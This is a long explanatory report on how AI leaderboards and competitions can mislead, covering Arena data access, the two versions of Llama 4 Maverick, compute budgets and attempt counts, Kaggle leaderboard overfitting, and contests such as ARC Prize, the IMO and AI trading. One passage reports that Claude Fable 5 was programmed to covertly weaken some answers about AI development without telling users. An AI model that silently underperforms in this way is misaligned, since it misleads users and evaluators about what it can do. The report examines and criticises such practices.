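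To find out how much a developer could gain from training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) three versions of a small Cohere model. Arena battles supplied none, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and Cohere's own data supplied the rest. The training was otherwise the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

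| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale, and three-quarters of the gain came with the first 30% of Arena data. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena.

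LMArena replied that the experiment wasn't about Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had pointed to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's own rankings. That correlation means models good at one are usually good at the other, but it doesn't show that training on Arena data raises both scores by the same amount. GPT-4o may rate the new answers higher for qualities that people don't value. The researchers could have settled this by entering the three versions on Arena.

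MMLU is also the wrong test of whether the improvement was narrow. Arena's data consists of people's questions to chatbots, and training on it might make a model better at conversation generally, which a multiple-choice exam would hardly measure. A better test would use open-ended questions from people who have never used Arena. If the model improved just as much on those, it would have learned something useful from the data, and the complaint would be that some developers get more of it than others.

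The gain for leading models is also hard to estimate from this experiment. Singh and colleagues think their result is an underestimate, because they barely tuned the training and large developers may have five to ten times as much Arena data as they used. But a leading developer already has plenty of conversations from its own chatbot. The experiment also started with a small model that lost three-quarters of its comparisons, and that model had much more room to improve than one near the top of the ranking.

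### What Arena has changed

Arena has partly addressed the complaint about silent retirement. LMArena promised in a 2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, to record retired models in a public list from 15 June of that year, and the current policy keeps the list. The list helps readers identify scores that may be out of date, but it wouldn't include a model that Arena rarely shows and hasn't retired.

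When Singh and colleagues wrote, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if it had two newer successors "and/or" if more than three developers offered a better model at the same or a lower price. The researchers objected that nobody could check how Arena applied this rule, and suggested retiring the lowest-ranked 30% each of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models. Arena's current policy sets no minimum number of votes and gives only examples of reasons for retirement, so outsiders have even less to check.

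Arena has also become vaguer about how it samples models. In its April 2026 policy, Arena mentioned "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". In the version in force by October, it says only that it makes adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Both versions guarantee that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models. Unreleased models can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles, always against a public model, and supply up to 40% of the answers visitors see. The developers testing those models would receive the prompts.

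Arena has also dropped two commitments on data. In its 2025 policy, it promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July of that year and offered developers early access, on request, to data from their own models. Arena now says it releases "a fraction" of its data to the public and gives conversations to developers that test unreleased models. The current policy sets no limit on how developers may use the prompts they receive.

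Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 audit. Singh and colleagues still gave 61.4% as the proprietary share in their NeurIPS slides at the end of that year. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of eight computer scientists, lists unequal access to data among concerns about leaderboards but doesn't measure it. Researchers could estimate current sampling rates with another scrape, but they would need records from Arena or the developers to find out which developers received which conversations.

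## Which version of a system is allowed to count

Even a ranking based on fairly gathered votes can mislead buyers if they get a different model from the one that earned the score. A developer can tune a version for the test, change a model after an evaluator has listed it, or run the tested model with more computing power than most customers would pay for. Evaluators try to prevent some of this with eligibility rules that limit which models or systems may appear in a ranking or contest.

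### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. In the launch statement, which Willison reproduced, Meta praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and, in the same sentence, cited the score of a different model, "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena".

The experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta, which had tested 27 private variants before the launch, put "Experimental" in this model's name and, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, described it as optimised for conversation. But many users assumed it was the public release, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. They soon noticed that the model they could download didn't write in the same expressive, emoji-filled style.

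On 8 April, Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and said it would add the downloadable version. In the statement, quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena also promised to update its rules.

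The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the released version ranked 32nd by 12 April. The fall looks larger in rank than in score because many models had similar scores.

| Version of Maverick | Ranking | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Arena | 2nd |
| Experimental | Arena, adjusted for style | 5th |
| Released | Arena | 32nd |
| Released | Epoch AI's index, at launch | 15th of 101 |

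The adjusted ranking uses Arena's style control, which estimates how much voters favour long or heavily formatted answers and removes that advantage from the scores. Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, so length and formatting probably don't explain most of the difference between the two versions. Meta may also have changed the model's tone, which style control might not capture, or made its answers more useful in conversation.

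The released model was better than 32nd place suggests. Epoch AI's page *Llama 4 Maverick* lists it as 15th at launch on the research group's index of many tests. Artificial Analysis put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind a model from DeepSeek.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun wasn't a neutral witness, since he was leaving to start a company and was the source for The Decoder's harsh account of Meta's AI work. But his description fits what happened on Arena. Meta had earlier denied a different accusation, that it trained Llama 4 on test questions, and LeCun's quoted remarks don't contradict that denial.

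LMArena was also partly responsible. It had given second place to a version that nobody could download, yet later that spring it wrote that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models.

### What Arena requires now

Arena currently lists a model only if the public can download it, use it through a paid programming interface (an API) with published prices, or use it in a service such as ChatGPT. There is also a route for models that aren't out yet. A developer can offer a model early in Arena's own chat and receive a preliminary score, on four conditions:

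- It must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score.
- It must confirm in writing that the early model is identical to the one it intends to release.
- It must keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.
- If it breaks any of these commitments, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again.

The Maverick episode would have clearly violated these rules if Meta had used the early-release route. But the policy doesn't specify who checks whether two versions are identical, or how. In Maverick's case, users could download the released model and see that it behaved differently. With a closed model, they can compare answers but can't inspect the model itself.

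Arena could compare scores before and after release, but this would detect only large differences. With the minimum of 1,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 11 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 15.5, so the scores must differ by about 30 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. If the released version were truly 30 points worse, Arena would detect this only about half the time. In mid-November 2026, 30 points was most of the gap between first and twentieth place.

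A more sensitive test would be to send the same prompts to both versions and compare the answers. Arena may do this privately, but its policy doesn't commit it to doing so. Enforcement could also be awkward, because Arena would have to accuse a developer that might be a customer.

The written confirmation applies only to the early-release route. A developer can instead test a model under a code name and then release it through its own service. Arena will mark the score as preliminary, but the policy doesn't explicitly require the developer to confirm that it released the version it tested.

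Identical models can also behave differently when given different instructions. In its April 2026 policy, Arena let developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. A developer could use one to make answers warmer or longer without changing the model. Arena has since removed the sentence that let developers choose the prompt, but the current policy doesn't specify whether they may still supply one, or whether it must match the one that customers get.

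The policy also doesn't cover what happens when a developer updates a model after Arena has listed it. In practice, Arena sometimes separates versions by date. In March 2026 it renamed an older version of xAI's image model to include the date and gave the plain name to the latest version, according to Arena's changelog. It has also listed the same image model separately when another company hosted it. This works when Arena knows about the change. If a developer improves or weakens a model without telling anyone, the old votes keep the score from reflecting much of the change. If a model with 10,000 votes suddenly becomes 30 points worse, its score will fall by only about five points over the next 2,000 votes.

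### One name for several systems

Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to say which system a score describes. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and Arena added it to five leaderboards the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to the model on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

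Under the 30-day rule, Arena should have removed Fable 5. Its changelog lists no removal, although it doesn't record every change of this kind. The changelog does show that Arena added Fable 5 to its search leaderboard on 15 June, when nobody could use the model.

The restored Fable 5 had a new safety filter that sent more requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, which was about ten points below its June result but still ranked first. Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, which was the right response to a changed product. The changelog doesn't mention a similar recalculation for the main text ranking.

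Fable 5's answers had sometimes come from another model even in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's filters screened every prompt for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. API users got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, published scores for both arrangements. With the fallback on, Fable 5 answered 93.18% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and came second. When Vals counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. Each score is useful to customers who will use that arrangement, but neither measures Fable 5's scientific knowledge. On Vals's overall index, which had few questions on the restricted subjects,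 the choice of arrangement changed the score by only 0.22 points.

Evaluators could at least find these substitutions in their logs. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also programmed the model to weaken its answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. A day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. It had estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic, so the effect on a general ranking would have been negligible. On a test of AI research, however, an evaluator could have mistaken deliberate weakness for lack of skill.

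### One try, five tries or a vote

The same model can also get very different scores depending on how many tries it gets at each question, and how much computing power and which supporting software it is allowed to use.

Single-attempt accuracy, often written pass@1, is the chance that one try is correct. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k tries is correct. In majority voting, the system answers several times and submits its most common answer. Developers sometimes call this consensus, so "cons@64" means a vote among 64 tries.

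If a system has probability p of solving a question on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system solves a question 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent tries is correct is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Voting among the five tries may help or hurt, depending on whether the wrong answers agree.

| Scoring rule for the same system | Chance of credit |
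|---|---|
| One try | 30% |
| Any of five tries | 83% |
| Vote among five, wrong answers all different | 54% |
| Vote among five, wrong answers all the same | 16% |

(The 54% assumes that the system breaks ties at random.)

The 83% is useful to a customer only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. A programmer can often run tests on five pieces of code and keep the one that passes, but a person with five different answers to a medical question may have no way to choose. Majority voting doesn't need a checker, but it can make a system more consistently wrong.

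The formula also overstates the gain when tries aren't independent. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, cautioned in a 2026 lecture, recorded in Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, that repeated attempts may duplicate the same mistake. A system that averages 30% might solve the same 30% of the questions every time and never solve the others, in which case five tries would still give 30%.

In *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on programming tasks (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once (95%). If every run had an independent 92% chance of success, three tries per task would have solved nearly 100% of the tasks. But the model apparently failed one task all three times, which accounts for three of its five failures. The 63 runs cost $75 in total, or about $1.19 each.

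xAI's charts for Grok 3, published in February 2025, show what can happen when attempt budgets differ. The company reported that Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini had beaten OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam for strong secondary-school students. Data Phoenix explained that xAI's highest scores came from a vote among 64 tries.

| Model | One try | Vote among 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
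| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not on xAI's chart |

Inside Telecom's *xAI’s Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks* reported OpenAI's objection that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's score with 64 tries. With one try each, OpenAI's model was ahead of both of xAI's. Grok 3's two scores could both be accurate, but the comparison used a vote over 64 tries only for xAI's models. The ranking of the two Grok models also depended on the number of tries, since the smaller one did better with a single try. Each paper in this exam has only 15 questions, so one question on a paper is worth 6.7 points, as much as Grok 3's claimed lead over o3-mini-high.

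### Plotting performance against cost

Giving every model the same number of tries doesn't make the comparison equal, because one model may use far more computing in a single try than another does in ten. Arena labels many entries with their reasoning setting, such as "high" or "max", and sometimes with the supporting software. These labels help, but each developer defines its own "max".

In 2026, at the leading machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposed reporting curves of performance against compute, meaning the computing that a model uses while answering. He wrote in the abstract of *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that "single-number benchmarks obscure both capability and safety-relevant trends". On a slide for Stanford (2026), he wrote, "Score vs Compute/Time is the right way to eval".

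A curve of scores across budgets might matter because the budget can determine which model wins. Suppose model A scores 60% when it may spend $1 per question and 65% when it may spend $100, while model B scores 50% and 80%. An evaluator that reports only one budget has chosen the winner, perhaps without realising it. A customer with thousands of routine questions should probably buy A, while someone with one very valuable problem should buy B.

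Brown works for OpenAI, which sells computing and so benefits if people think of high spending as normal. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't sell models, reached a similar conclusion. Its researchers ran AI agents with different limits on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software tests by about 25%. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, agents solved about 8% of tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. Newer models gained more from extra computing than older ones, so a low limit can also make progress look slower than it is.

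More computing doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its work, for example by running code. METR (2026) still typically reports scores at one fixed budget, and says that this is enough for most purposes when scores level off early. But an evaluator has to test higher budgets to find out whether scores level off.

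The curves can mislead. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that OpenAI drew its well-known chart of this kind with a logarithmic cost axis, on which each equal step multiplies the cost. If every tenfold increase in spending adds ten percentage points, the chart shows a straight line, but reaching 90% costs 1,000 times as much as reaching 60%. Printing the price beside each point would help. When curves cross, developers and platforms also have no single winner to publicise.

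### Strong systems that rankings leave out

Rules that exclude models buyers can't use also keep some of the strongest models off the leaderboard. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its Mythos model on 7 April 2026 and declined to release it publicly. Arena couldn't rank any model from Anthropic's strongest class until Fable 5 came out two months later. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but a score for Fable 5 includes the effects of its public safeguards.

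Arena, then called LMArena, wrote in 2025 that it ranks only publicly available models so that people can use them and verify the results. That is a good reason to exclude restricted models, and the rule suits someone choosing a product. A government trying to learn what AI can do needs a list that includes restricted models, because they may matter to national security. Artificial Analysis uses a broader rule, which let it rank Gemini 4 Carbon while access was still limited.

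Since April 2026, Arena has narrowed its own rule to "first-party" models available to the "global" public. A model sold in only one country therefore doesn't qualify, however good it is. The word "first-party" also seems to exclude products that one company builds on another company's model, even if the added software makes them better at a particular job.

A developer's terms can also keep a public model out of a ranking. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on the model because this would have exposed its secret questions. The decision protected future results but left out one of the strongest models available.

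Expensive configurations can go untested even when the model itself is eligible. In an AISI simulated hacking exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. At Fable 5's launch prices, that many tokens would cost between $300 and $1,500, depending on how many the model read and how many it wrote. An evaluator with hundreds of tasks therefore has a reason to set a lower limit, and contests that cap computing can also exclude these configurations.

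AISI also estimates the longest cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The estimate was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. As the price of tokens falls, more customers will be able to afford the larger budget, and a score based on the smaller one will be a poorer measure of what they can do with the models.

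## Public competitions and what winning them shows

In a public competition, the organiser fixes the questions and rules before anyone knows who will benefit. Whether the winner deserves the title depends mainly on how well the organiser hides the test and how many questions it contains.

### Hidden answers and a final score

Kaggle, which Google owns, is the most widely used host of machine-learning contests. In a typical contest, a sponsor supplies the data and a prize. Entrants receive training examples with answers and test examples without them, and submit predictions for the whole test. Kaggle scores each submission separately on two parts of the test, without telling entrants which examples belong to which part. The score on one part appears on a public leaderboard straight away. The score on the other part, called the private score, decides the winner and stays secret until the contest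 ends. Kaggle also limits how often a team may submit.

This arrangement kept the wrong team from winning a contest, with close to 2,000 participants, on finding the Higgs boson in particle-physics data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public leaderboard fell to eighth in the final ranking. The team said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting its system semi-automatically to raise the public score. Researchers call this overfitting, meaning that a system improves on one set of test questions without getting better at the task.

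### How scores give away the answers

Every public score contains a little information about the hidden answers. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a way to exploit this without any knowledge of the subject. On a test of yes-or-no questions, an entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then answers each question the way most of the kept sets did. Each kept set is right slightly more often than wrong on the public questions, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages.

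With 4,000 public questions, as in Blum and Hardt's experiment, 1,000 random submissions should produce a combined answer that scores about 61% on those questions but still about 50% on the private ones. The false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public questions. A limit of five submissions a day wouldn't prevent the attack, but would make it take 200 days.

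Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. Suppose the previous best is 80% and the minimum step is one percentage point. Submissions that score 74% and 80.6% both get the answer "80%", while one that scores 82.3% gets "82%". The attack fails because the entrant can no longer tell slightly lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

They prove that the best score on display will, with high probability, differ from the true best by no more than a constant times

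(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where scores run from 0 to 1. This holds however cleverly the entrant uses the feedback. With 4,000 questions, going from 1,000 to 100,000 submissions multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 9%.

The guarantee is much weaker for small tests. With 1,000 submissions and 100 questions, the expression above is about 0.49, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder allows severe overfitting of the leaderboard when the sample is small. Entrants can also open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds.

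Blum and Hardt also tried a practical version of the Ladder on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. It barely changed the top ten, which suggests that the Ladder does little harm in an honest contest, but that contest had little overfitting to prevent. In tests on the private data, they found that only the eighth and ninth of the top ten public submissions differed significantly from the first, so luck may have decided much of the order even without overfitting.

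### What happened in practice

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of overfitting. In the largest contest scored by accuracy, which had 35,247 submissions, the public and private scores were almost the same. Even among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest accuracy-scored contests, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point.

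Five of the 34 accuracy contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the test at random. The other four had tests that were very small, such as one with 90 public questions, or small in effect, such as one whose roughly 4,000 examples came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples.

Blum and Hardt had offered a possible reason for results like these. If entrants use the leaderboard only to check whether a new version scores well above their previous best, they already behave as though the Ladder were in place.

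The later evidence is less systematic. *MS MARCO* (2021) examined a leaderboard for search systems and found that the leader on 5,793 public queries could expect to come third or fourth on a private set of only 45, a drop that chance could explain. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that entrants can easily overfit a public leaderboard, but several of its examples are the contests with the largest gaps between public and private scores. Those contests confirm that overfitting occurs but don't show that it is common. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) still concludes that overfitting was not the main problem, though it relies on the 2019 research.

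The reassuring result from 2019 applies to large tests, and many contests between today's AI systems use small ones. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent entries each had a true score of 50%, the luckiest would score about 69%. Real entrants borrow from one another, and their entries tend to fail on the same tasks, so the effect would be smaller, but nobody could tell how much smaller from the winning score.

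### What the participants gain

A sponsor can get many teams to work on its problem while paying only the winners. Organisers gain attention and sometimes fees, and entrants gain a result that they didn't grade themselves. For a large company, this publicity is probably worth more than the prize. When two of its researchers won ARC Prize 2025, NVIDIA, which sells the chips used to train most AI models, announced "a breakthrough in scalable, economical AGI-style reasoning". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

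Entry rules can also give sponsors an advantage. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence has a track for AI models, and its 2026 rules allow each organisation to enter up to three, including at most one internal model that the public can't use (IOAI, 2026). The first entry is free, or the first two for sponsors, and each additional entry costs €25,000. Three entries therefore cost a sponsor €25,000 and any other organisation €50,000.

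All the entries appear on one leaderboard, so an organisation with three entries has three chances to advertise a high ranking. The limit stops a rich developer from entering thirty models, which Arena's current policy does not do. But the fee mostly limits the entrants with the least money, because it is trivial for a leading developer and may be prohibitive for a university group.

### ARC Prize and the two versions of o3

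ARC Prize tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The organisers want useful methods to become public, and they make openness a condition of competing officially, according to their page on the 2026 contest. Entrants' systems run under strict computing limits. ARC Prize reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025. Nobody won the grand prize, and the best entry solved 24% of the private tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, at a cost of $0.20 per task.

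In 2026 the organisers added a third version, in which systems must learn unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for a perfect score. The organisers also pay the leading open-source entries partway through the year, starting with a $37,500 prize for the period to the end of June. Other teams can then build on those methods before the final deadline, whereas a single prize at the end would reward teams for keeping good ideas to themselves.

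Developers of commercial models mostly can't enter on these terms because they don't publish their models. Testing such a model over the internet also sends the puzzles to its developer. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that ARC Prize therefore created a separate "semi-private" set of tasks for commercial models, with its own leaderboard. Even if a developer kept those tasks and trained on them, the contest's private set would not be exposed.

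OpenAI's o3 made the semi-private leaderboard famous in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of the test within the leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, which exceeded the limit, but journalists could still use that score in headlines.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the preview model ARC Prize had tested. The Decoder reported that the released model did better than its predecessor, o1, but remained well behind the preview. It scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize added a correction to the top of its original post and tested the released model separately. Both of the preview's scores were accurate, but customers who paid for o3 in April got a different system.

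Contest scores and commercial scores also measure different things. By the time the 2026 contest opened, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the first two versions of the test as effectively saturated, largely because developers had added supporting software to strong models. The winning score of 24% in 2025 was evidence of what a small, open system could do for 20 cents a task, but it was little evidence of the limits of AI.

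### Two gold medals and one official grading

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives secondary-school students six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that its experimental model had solved five of the problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

IMO coordinators, the mathematicians who mark the students' work, graded Google's proofs. OpenAI hadn't officially entered. Himalaya Times (2025) reported that the company recruited three former medallists, who marked each proof independently. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reported an objection from Google DeepMind's Thang Luong that nobody had marked OpenAI's proofs under the official guidelines. Luong worked for a rival, but his objection was fair because losing one mark would have changed the medal.

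OpenAI published its proofs, so outsiders could check them. In the comments on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one reader who had examined three solutions from each company thought that all of them would probably earn full marks. Published proofs allow a stronger check than a secret marking scheme, at least for a problem that a model has solved completely. The scheme matters more when a proof has a gap and the marker has to decide how many marks to deduct.

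The IMO's confirmation of Google's result covered less than many readers probably assumed. Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the IMO had confirmed the answers but had not reviewed Google's system or processes. They also disclosed that Google had given the model extra training for this kind of problem, along with a collection of good solutions and some general hints for Olympiad questions. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, told the press that the organisation could not validate how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, which quotes Dolinar, adds that models often generate several solutions and submit the best, an option the students didn't have.

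According to the coordinator's post, company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to judge proofs on the spot. Official marking involves confidential marking schemes, input from team leaders and discussion among the coordinators. The coordinator doesn't name the companies, and Google's proofs may have had a more careful review before its announcement two days later.

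The post also points out that the IMO publishes every student's marks, including the zeros. The IMO had no formal agreement with the AI companies, so a company that did badly could say nothing. The public learned which companies had done well but not how many had tried, which is the same problem as selective disclosure on Arena.

The two companies also disagreed about when to announce. OpenAI published on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony, and Google waited until Monday. In remarks collected by Willison, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the IMO board had originally asked all the laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had spoken to someone on the board before sharing its results. Whatever the board told each company, OpenAI got the first headlines without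 official grading. An organiser could remove this advantage by requiring entrants to agree in advance to a shared publication date.

Even a perfectly run Olympiad would have been a poor test of which model was better, because both models got the same score. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the mix of problems made the result especially uninformative. On a widely used difficulty scale, five of the six problems were rated 25 or lower and the sixth was rated 50. The models solved the five and failed the sixth, so their ability could have been almost anywhere between 25 and 50.

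In 2026, companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Huawei and the Chinese social-media company RedNote each announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reported that an investor, Deedy Das, had given the problems to four other leading models and that all four had scored a perfect 42. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) presented RedNote's result as a first, which it may have been under official marking. But the scores can't rank these six systems, because all of them reportedly got full marks.

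### When luck picks the winner

Contests for spectators usually have few trials, because an audience wants a result soon. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena (unrelated to the leaderboard Arena), which gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. The models could borrow to increase their bets, which magnified gains and losses. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reported the final balances.

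| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok (xAI) | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $4,126 | −59% |

Luck alone could have produced the 81-point gap between first and last, even if the six traders were equally skilled. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of six draws from a bell curve is about 2.53 standard deviations, so the average gap would be about 81 points if luck made returns vary with a standard deviation of 32 points. That much variation is believable for bets made with borrowed money on volatile prices, but one season isn't enough to show how much of the actual variation was luck.

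Repeating the contest would help, because luck tends to average out while differences in skill remain. If seasons are independent, a trader's average over R seasons has a standard deviation of 20/√R. After 16 seasons, the expected gap between the best and worst of six equally skilled traders falls from 51 points to about 13.

The number of seasons needed to detect a real difference depends on its size. Let d be the true difference between two traders' average returns. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% significance level, the contest needs about

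R = 2 × (2.8 × 20 / d)²

seasons. The 2.8 is larger when the organiser compares all fifteen pairs of six traders, because with more comparisons there are more chances of a false alarm.

| True difference per season | Seasons needed to compare two traders | Seasons needed to compare every pair of six |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 16 | 29 |
| 10 points | 63 | 115 |
| 5 points | about 250 | about 460 |

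Alpha Arena's first season lasted a little over two weeks. Sixty-three such seasons would take more than two years, and by then developers would have replaced all six models. Running many copies at once would help less than it seems, because they would all face the same market. An organiser could test models on old prices instead, but the models might have learned about those prices in training.

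Nof1 wrote in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that "early successes may be the result of luck" and promised more statistical rigour in later seasons. Stocktwits quoted the warning in *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*, then wrote that the results reinforced a growing view that Chinese AI was beginning to rival Western systems.

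A separate trading test gave that view mixed support. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* found that Qwen again made the most money in live currency markets, gaining 9.9%, while DeepSeek, which came second in Alpha Arena, did worst, losing 15.1%. Qwen's second win is some evidence of skill, but among six equally skilled models, the previous winner would win again one time in six.

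Chess games are much easier to repeat. In August 2025, Google launched Kaggle Game Arena with a knockout event for eight general-purpose models. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* lists matches of up to four games. A model with a 75% chance of winning each match would win all three rounds only 42% of the time. The second-best model could also go out in the first round if it met the best one there.

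OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final of an AI chess tournament. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses to Sam Altman’s OpenAI in AI chess tournament* (2025) presented this as a contest between the two companies' leaders. If the models had been equal and no games had been drawn, the chance of a 4–0 result for either side would have been one in eight.

Google said in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that the final ranking would come from a separate system in which every model played every other, not from the knockout. Chessdom (2025) reported more than 40 matches per pairing, or at least 1,120 in total, with o3 rated 1,686 and Grok 4 rated 1,395. At that gap, o3 would be expected to score about 84% against Grok, so a 4–0 win for o3 would be quite likely. The best player had won the exhibition, but the games needed to establish that were not broadcast.

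Google organised this contest, owned the platform and had two of the eight entrants, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither reached the final, so the result gives no reason to suspect favouritism. The conflict of interest remains, because Google also chooses which games to add. In early 2026 it added poker and the social-deduction game Werewolf. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) acknowledges that in poker, models must also overcome "the luck of the deal". A reliable poker ranking will therefore probably require far more hands than a chess ranking requires games.

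## Evaluations that developers run, fund or control access to

A developer that reports its own scores can see the results before deciding which to publish, unlike an entrant in a public competition. The developer gives up some of that control when it pays someone else to build a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and more when it lets outsiders examine its internal data.

| Arrangement | Who picks the test | Who sees the questions | Who runs it | Who can block publication |
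|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported launch score | The developer | The developer, unless the test's owner keeps them secret | Usually the developer | The developer |
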